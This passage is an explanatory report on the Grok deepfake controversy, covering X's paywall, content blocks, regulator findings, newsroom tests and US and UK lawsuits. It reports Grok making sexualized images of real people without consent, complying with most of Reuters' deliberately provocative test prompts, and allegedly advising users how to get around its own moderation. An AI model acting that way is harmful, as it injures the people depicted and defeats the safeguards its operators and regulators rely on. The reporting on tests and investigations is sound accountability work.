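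American officials mostly relied on laws against making and spreading the images. On 16 January Bonta, who had announced an investigation earlier that week, sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter giving it five days to confirm what it was doing about the images. His office said the letter ordered xAI to stop "creating" non-consensual sexual images as well as "facilitating" them. The order to stop "creating" them conflicts with X's defence, which treats the user as the creator and Grok as the instrument. If xAI is itself a creator, knowing the customer's name does not remove its own liability. Bonta wrote two days after X announced the content block, so he was not responding to the paywall alone.

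A week later, on 23 January, a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia also wrote to xAI. They acknowledged that its recent measures appeared to have reduced the number of sexualized images, but wanted assurance that the improvement would last. Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, one of the group's leaders, called the misuse "entirely predictable" (North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026)). The group wrote that the ability to make such images appeared to be "a feature, not a bug" (Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI* (2026)).

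The attorneys general asked xAI how it would:

- make Grok incapable of producing non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material
- remove the images that it had already made
- act against the users who had requested them
- let X users decide whether Grok could edit their content

In its summary of the letter's first demand, the law firm Kelley Drye specifies that xAI should "not just put behind a paywall" the ability to make such images (Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*). The firm notes that most of the signatories had not announced a formal investigation, so the letter was mainly public pressure at that point.

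X could say it already agreed with the demand to punish users, and payment details might help it punish them. It had no comparable answer to the demand for user control, because the paywall still let a stranger with a subscription edit a woman's photo and gave her no way to refuse.

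## What tests, investigations and lawsuits have shown since

Conger and colleagues found that @grok posted significantly fewer images after X limited the feature to subscribers. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the group behind Bouchaud's report, shows that verified users accounted for 22 per cent of the account's images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards.

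Because verification comes with a subscription, 22 per cent is a reasonable stand-in for subscribers' share of the images, which X had never published. If subscribers had continued as before and everyone else had stopped, the paywall would have removed about 78 per cent of the images. Genevieve Oh's figure of 6,700 sexualized images an hour would have fallen to about 1,500, assuming subscribers requested them as often as other users did. That is a big cut for a measure X introduced overnight, but it would still have left about 35,000 a day.

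The share of images showing people in minimal attire also fell, from 53 per cent of those AI Forensics collected from @grok between 25 December and 1 January to less than 10 per cent on 13 and 14 January. A paywall can't easily explain this, because it removes harmless images along with sexual ones. AI Forensics took the drop as a sign that X had added some safeguards, and the timing fits xAI's later statement that a content block had been running on @grok since 8 January.

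A fall that large in two weeks looks more like the effect of a filter than of changes in users' behavior. But subscribers may also have behaved better because X knew who they were, as X had hoped, and some users probably got bored or were scared off by the news coverage.

On these figures, the paywall and the change in content would each have cut the number of revealing images by roughly four-fifths. Together they would have cut it by about 96 per cent, from 53 to about two for every 100 original images. The calculation is rough, and "minimal attire" includes pictures that nobody would object to, but public replies almost certainly improved.

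X reported a much smaller fall, of about half, but it may have counted more than public replies, where the fall was probably steepest. xAI gave the Privacy Commissioner of Canada no figures showing whether its measures had worked in standalone Grok.

### What Grok would still make

The content block had gaps even in public replies. A week after X announced it, Conger and colleagues reported that @grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but had made pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A woman who had objected to a bikini picture would be unlikely to welcome these either.

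AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok outside public replies on 19 January, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026). The overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. The conversations also included deepfakes of politicians and images of people the researchers suspected were minors, which AI Forensics reported to the French authorities.

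This does not mean that most conversations with Grok were sexual. Outsiders can see a private conversation only if the user shares a link to it, and people who share links are not a random sample. Some of the conversations may also have taken place before the January changes.

Two newsrooms tested the tools directly, using pictures of reporters who had agreed to it. CBS News ran its test on 26 January from a device in the UK, and also made the device appear to be in Belgium and the United States (*X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent*, 2026). A reporter for The Verge used photos of himself, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. The table shows their results alongside what Conger and colleagues saw in public replies.

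| Source | Route | Payment needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | Public Grok replies | Yes | Bikinis mostly refused, other swimwear made |
| CBS News | Grok on X, verified account | Yes | Reporter shown in a transparent bikini |
| CBS News | Standalone app | No | Same as on X |
| The Verge | Grok tab on X | No | Clothing removed from a man's photo |
| The Verge | Standalone app and website | No | Same as in the tab |

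The CBS test is the most relevant to the paywall, because it shows that a subscriber could still get such an image on X twelve days after the company promised a block that covered subscribers. CBS does not specify whether its verified account used a public reply or the Grok tab, so the test doesn't prove that the block on @grok had failed. The Verge's result is a bigger problem for X's argument about accountability, because the Grok website edited the reporter's photos without requiring an account or a payment card.

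When CBS asked Grok about consent, it replied that it treated such edits as fiction if it could not identify the person in the photo. A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence of how its filters work. But in a larger test, Reuters reporters addressed the same excuse by telling Grok that the people in the photos had not consented.

Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women, sent Grok 98 prompts asking it to make photos of people sexually provocative or humiliating, according to TechStory. Some of the photos showed friends and colleagues fully clothed. In the first round, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, or 82 per cent. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had described the person as particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the picture would be used to degrade them. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*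 reports that Grok edited photos of people whom reporters had described as abuse victims.

Reuters published these results in February. They show that the chatbot's filters were still weak after X had announced its new rules. The prompts were deliberately provocative, so the 82 per cent figure does not estimate how often Grok complied with ordinary users. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Reuters also found the public account was no longer producing the same flood of images, which agrees with the other evidence. X had largely cleaned up the public threads, but much the same tool still worked in private.

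WIRED found explicit material on standalone Grok as late as June. It examined publicly viewable images and videos that users had made with Grok Imagine, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Some showed celebrities and a politician nude or performing sexual acts. By then xAI had stopped free users from making images in Grok's Imagine tab, so paying subscribers probably made the newer ones. Others may have been older images that xAI had failed to remove.

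Victims in the United States have since gained a way to get such images taken down, but only if they know the images exist. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General noted in January that the federal Take It Down Act would require companies to honour removal requests from May 2026.

### Catching the people responsible

X told the Canadian regulator that it had suspended users for "repeated or egregious" violations and reported some of them to the police, but it gave no totals. The wording suggests that someone who used Grok to undress a colleague in a single photo might have kept their account.

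The figures in xAI's lawsuit against Terry Harwood amount to about one arrest for every 300 reports to the US child-protection clearing house. The ratio may improve because investigations take time, and one offender can account for many reports. But the figures don't separate subscribers from free users, so it's unclear from them whether payment details helped the police find anyone. SpaceX is now suing at least two people in the United States over child sexual abuse material it alleges they made with Grok, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026), a Reuters story.

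The AI Forensics figures are also a reason to doubt that identification deters people much. Before the limit, verified users requested more than a fifth of @grok's images, and about half of all its images showed people in minimal attire. Unless subscribers wanted very different pictures from everyone else, many of them were making revealing images of people even though X already had their payment details.

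### Paid access spreads

Around 20 March, free users began complaining that they could no longer use Grok Imagine. CTech reported that paying users' quotas had also shrunk, and that people on X were arguing over whether this was a technical fault or a way to sell subscriptions. LatestLY's *xAI Restricts Grok Imagine Image and Video Generation to SuperGrok Subscribers* (2026) reported that on 23 March an account called X Daily News posted that an xAI employee had confirmed the tool would be paid-only "in the near term". The post gave user growth as the reason.

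The Canadian findings confirm that xAI closed the Imagine tab to free users, but they give a different reason. xAI listed the closure among its recent measures to stop Grok from producing material that broke its rules. Both safety and a shortage of computing power may have been reasons, but the smaller quotas for paying users fit a shortage better. The closure also came more than two months after the limit on public replies, a long time to leave free access open if xAI considered it dangerous.

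It is harder to establish what free users can do now. In October SpaceX renamed xAI to SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI) and began selling a single subscription for X and Grok, starting at $8 a month. SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) offers free users limited daily access to Grok and lists image generation among Grok's features, but doesn't specify whether the free plan includes it. The clearest account is still the one xAI gave the Canadian regulator before June, which was that free users could make nothing in the Imagine tab and a limited amount in the chat tab.

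### What regulators have concluded

Canada's privacy commissioner has gone further than any other regulator. On 11 June the commissioner found that X and xAI had broken the country's private-sector privacy law in two ways. They had used people's personal information to make sexualized deepfakes without valid consent, and for a purpose that a reasonable person would consider inappropriate.

The commissioner rejected the companies' argument that the user collects and uses the information, because X and xAI built the tool, ran it and made it available as part of a business. This reasoning conflicts with the main idea behind the paywall, that responsibility lies with an identifiable customer. X can identify the subscriber who requested an image from their payment card, but the law required consent from the person shown in it.

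The findings date both the paywall and the block on @grok to 8 January. The commissioner judged the companies' response as a whole to be insufficient, without assessing the paywall separately. People could still make and share the images on X, and the companies had taken more than ten days to introduce technical limits after starting their crisis protocol on 28 December.

The commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine on all their products until they could show that their safeguards worked. The suspension would have applied to subscribers too, so the commissioner evidently did not think that charging for the tool made it safe enough to keep running. The companies refused, saying that a suspension was unwarranted, but agreed to annual external audits and quarterly reports with statistics on how well their safeguards work. The commissioner welcomed these commitments but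 considered the complaint unresolved. The companies have not yet published evidence of how each safeguard performs, though the audits could eventually provide it.

In the UK, Ofcom had not reached a provisional decision by its last update, on 14 October. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the regulator has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and made no findings on its duties to protect children. Ofcom had discovered that, in certain circumstances, accounts not verified as adults' could reach pornography behind X's age checks. X fixed the problem, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom said it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

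In February, Ofcom announced that its own researchers would examine X and Grok on X over two months, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026). The October update contains no results from this audit. They could be valuable because Ofcom, unlike a newsroom, can compare what it sees with internal records that it has forced X to hand over.

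Ofcom could still consider the paywall in the narrower case. X must take proportionate measures to keep people from encountering illegal intimate images, and it could argue that ending most users' access to the tool was such a measure. Ofcom would then have to decide whether that was enough when subscribers could still post the generated images publicly.

Data protection authorities are looking at a different question, whether people's information was used lawfully. The UK Information Commissioner's Office opened an investigation, as the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* notes, and so did Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises how X handles personal data across the EU. If they follow the Canadian reasoning, the paywall will not help X much, because requiring a subscription did not secure the consent of the person in the photo.

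The European Commission's case covers only the version of Grok built into X, but the most explicit material that AI Forensics and WIRED described came from Grok's own website and app. AI Forensics called this "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that a company can follow the rules in one place and still offer the same capability where the rules don't apply.

An EU ban on nudification tools (AI systems that make nude or sexual images of real people without their consent) began to apply in December 2026. Because it targets the tools themselves, it could cover standalone Grok as well as Grok on X. A paywall would be a weak defence because the ban depends on what a system makes.

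### The lawsuits

The companies relied partly on the paywall in the Amsterdam case, but the court ruled for Offlimits in its interim judgement.

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon became the first US states to sue over Grok's images, several months after the City of Baltimore sued. They filed similar consumer protection cases against SpaceX in their own courts, seeking damages, penalties and orders forcing the company to comply. Both states accuse SpaceX of misleading people about Grok's safety while promoting its "spicy mode". Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, said the company had let consent be sidelined "to turn a profit", according to the Office of the Attorney General of Virginia's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*.

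Virginia's complaint alleges that the company began telling users in January that image generation was only for paying subscribers, and that this let it profit from the images without stopping them. It also alleges that state investigators found Grok's moderation inconsistent, and that the chatbot would advise users on how to get around it.

The first part of Virginia's allegation about the paywall is well supported if it means that abuse continued, as the CBS test and the figures on verified users both suggest. If it means that the limit made no difference, the evidence is against it, because the number of images in public replies clearly fell. The claim about profit is more modest than the accusation that X introduced the paywall to make money. Virginia could show that some subscribers paid for a tool they then used for abuse without proving that motive, but it has yet to prove either in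 court.

SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters. On the day of the filings, X's safety team posted a statement that did not directly address them. The team said the company had blocked prompts that could produce such imagery and had worked with the police. It blamed people who had deliberately broken the company's terms and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards".

This is probably true of some users. The companies told the Canadian regulator that people had used innocent-sounding words to get explicit results, and the Harwood case concerns someone accused of using false identities. But it does not describe January as a whole well. AI Forensics found that users did not need to circumvent anything, because Grok responded to simple, direct requests. The Reuters reporters did not hide their purpose either.

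More than a dozen people have also sued over sexual images that they say Grok made of them as adults or as children. In the UK, the MP Jess Asato is suing SpaceX after users generated sexualized images of her. The company denies her claims and argues that obviously fictitious AI-generated content can't breach anyone's privacy. The Canadian commissioner took the opposite view on a similar question, finding that a fake image of an identifiable person is still that person's personal information. The British court will apply its own law. If it accepts the company's argument, who made the images and whether they were paying subscribers may not matter to her case.
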